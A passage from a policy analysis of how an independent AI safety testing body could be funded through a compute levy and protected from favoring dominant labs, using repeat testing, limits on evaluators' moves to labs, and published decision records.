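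Suppose instead that the law imposes a 0.1% levy on $150 billion of computing. The five labs buy $100 billion of it, in the same proportions as before, and other customers buy the rest. If providers pass on the whole levy, the largest lab bears $40 million of it, or 27%. The lab can't withhold this money, because the providers owe the levy.

| What the largest lab does | Arrangement | Body's yearly loss | Engineers left |
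|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | Voluntary dues | $60 million | 30 |
| Refuses to pay | Compulsory levy | $0 | 90 |
| Moves a tenth of its computing beyond the levy's reach | Compulsory levy | $4 million | 86 |
| Gets the levy cut to a legal minimum of 0.05% | Compulsory levy | $75 million | 15 |

The last row shows the levy's weak point. A lab that can't refuse to pay may lobby to lower the rate, and if the legal range is wide, the body could lose even more than it would under voluntary dues. A minimum rate of 0.09% would limit this loss to $15 million and leave the body with 75 engineers. But the narrower range would make it harder to expand the body quickly if models became more dangerous.

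The body could survive without industry money, at least for testing. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, nearly half this hypothetical yearly budget, though donors may be spreading the money over several years. But outside money would not have got METR into a lab that refused to admit it. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests tying multiyear funding and model access together in one agreement, so that a lab couldn't quietly withdraw either. This would help most during a voluntary stage, when a lab could otherwise keep paying but stop sharing its models.

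### Matching safeguards to decisions

| Decision | Safeguard | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | The supervising agency sets them and publishes its reasons | It has fewer experts and answers to the president | Weak: the NASD's history |
| Designing tests | Lab employees advise, but the body's own staff write the final tests and keep some questions secret | Tests may miss problems that only the labs know about | Weak: separate teams at one rating agency |
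| Judging a borderline result | One published rule for handling uncertainty, and a second team that repeats a random fifth of tests | More testing and scarce staff | Strong for random checks as part of the Gujarat reform, but only at small and medium factories |
| Granting extra time | A fixed maximum, with published reasons for exceptions | Some useful models go offline while labs fix them | Weak: no measured effect |
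| Delaying a release | Automatic delay after a clear failure, a fast appeal to the supervising agency and a warning to the lab's board | False alarms hold back safe models | Moderate: mainly one nuclear case |
| Publishing a finding | The body publishes a verdict, and the supervising agency reads the full report and rules on redactions | More people hold sensitive information | Moderate: clients left badly reviewed auditors, most of them small |

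Repeating tests is the best first step, since it has the strongest evidence and addresses the decision most open to favoritism. If the body ran 40 evaluations a year at $1.5 million each, repeating eight of them would cost $12 million, or 8% of the budget in the example. The second team should not know the first team's result. Ideally it wouldn't know whose model it was testing either, but experienced evaluators would often guess. The teams should also come from different organizations if possible, because two groups that hoped to work for the same lab might make the same mistake.

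Restricting evaluators from taking jobs at labs would protect most of these decisions a little. The estimated benefits of such restrictions in government were small, and a long ban could drive away people who are already hard to recruit. A narrower rule would stop evaluators from working on a lab's models while they were discussing a job there, and make them wait a year after they last worked on its models before joining. The Council on Foreign Relations article also recommends stable careers in evaluation, so that people don't treat it as a step toward a job at a lab.

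A public majority on the board would most affect the budget and which risks the body tests, but it would do little about a junior evaluator who understated a result.

All these measures depend on someone noticing the problem. Thomas proposes that each lab name safety officers who can contact the SRO's board directly, and suggests that the people who approve safety tests might need a license from the SRO. A license would give them professional standing that didn't depend on one employer. No one has tested this in AI, but at Peach Bottom, engineers on site alerted the government.

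### Data to publish from the first year

FINRA's statistics can't settle whether it favors large firms, partly because they leave out most of what it decides privately. An AI body could avoid this by publishing a record of each model it tested, containing:

- whether the developer was a dominant lab, another member or a non-member, whether it was foreign, and whether the model was open-weight;
- the version of the test, the score, the margin of error and the limit;
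- what the staff recommended, what the body decided, and the position of anyone who changed the recommendation;
- how much extra time the developer requested and received, and how long any delay lasted;
- how many redactions the developer requested, how many the body accepted, and why;
- the result of any repeat test.

Each year, the body should also publish the number of complaints by source and outcome, its reasons for closing cases without action, each funder's share of the budget, and staff moves to and from the labs.

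With so few dominant labs, readers could often work out which one a record described. The body could wait six months before publishing and leave out technical details that would help an attacker or a competitor. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests separate levels of disclosure: public ratings, detailed findings for the lab, and classified details of dangerous abilities. A study of fairness could mostly use the public level, as long as that level included scores and decisions.

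A gap would take time to detect. Suppose the body passed 14 of 20 borderline models from dominant labs and 7 of 20 comparable ones from other developers. If it treated both groups equally, a difference at least this large would still occur about 6% of the time. If the same pass rates held across 40 models from each group, that chance would fall well below 1%. Reaching 40 would take four years at ten borderline models a year from each group, and the body would have to record its decisions in the same way throughout.

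Comparing staff recommendations with final decisions could reveal leniency toward dominant labs sooner. Suppose that in one year staff recommended failing ten models from dominant labs and ten from other developers, and senior officials overruled them in six of the dominant labs' cases and none of the others. A gap that large would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. But staff who expected to be overruled might stop recommending failures for dominant labs, so the gap would disappear from the record. The repeat tests would still show the leniency, because the second team would keep failing models that the first had passed.
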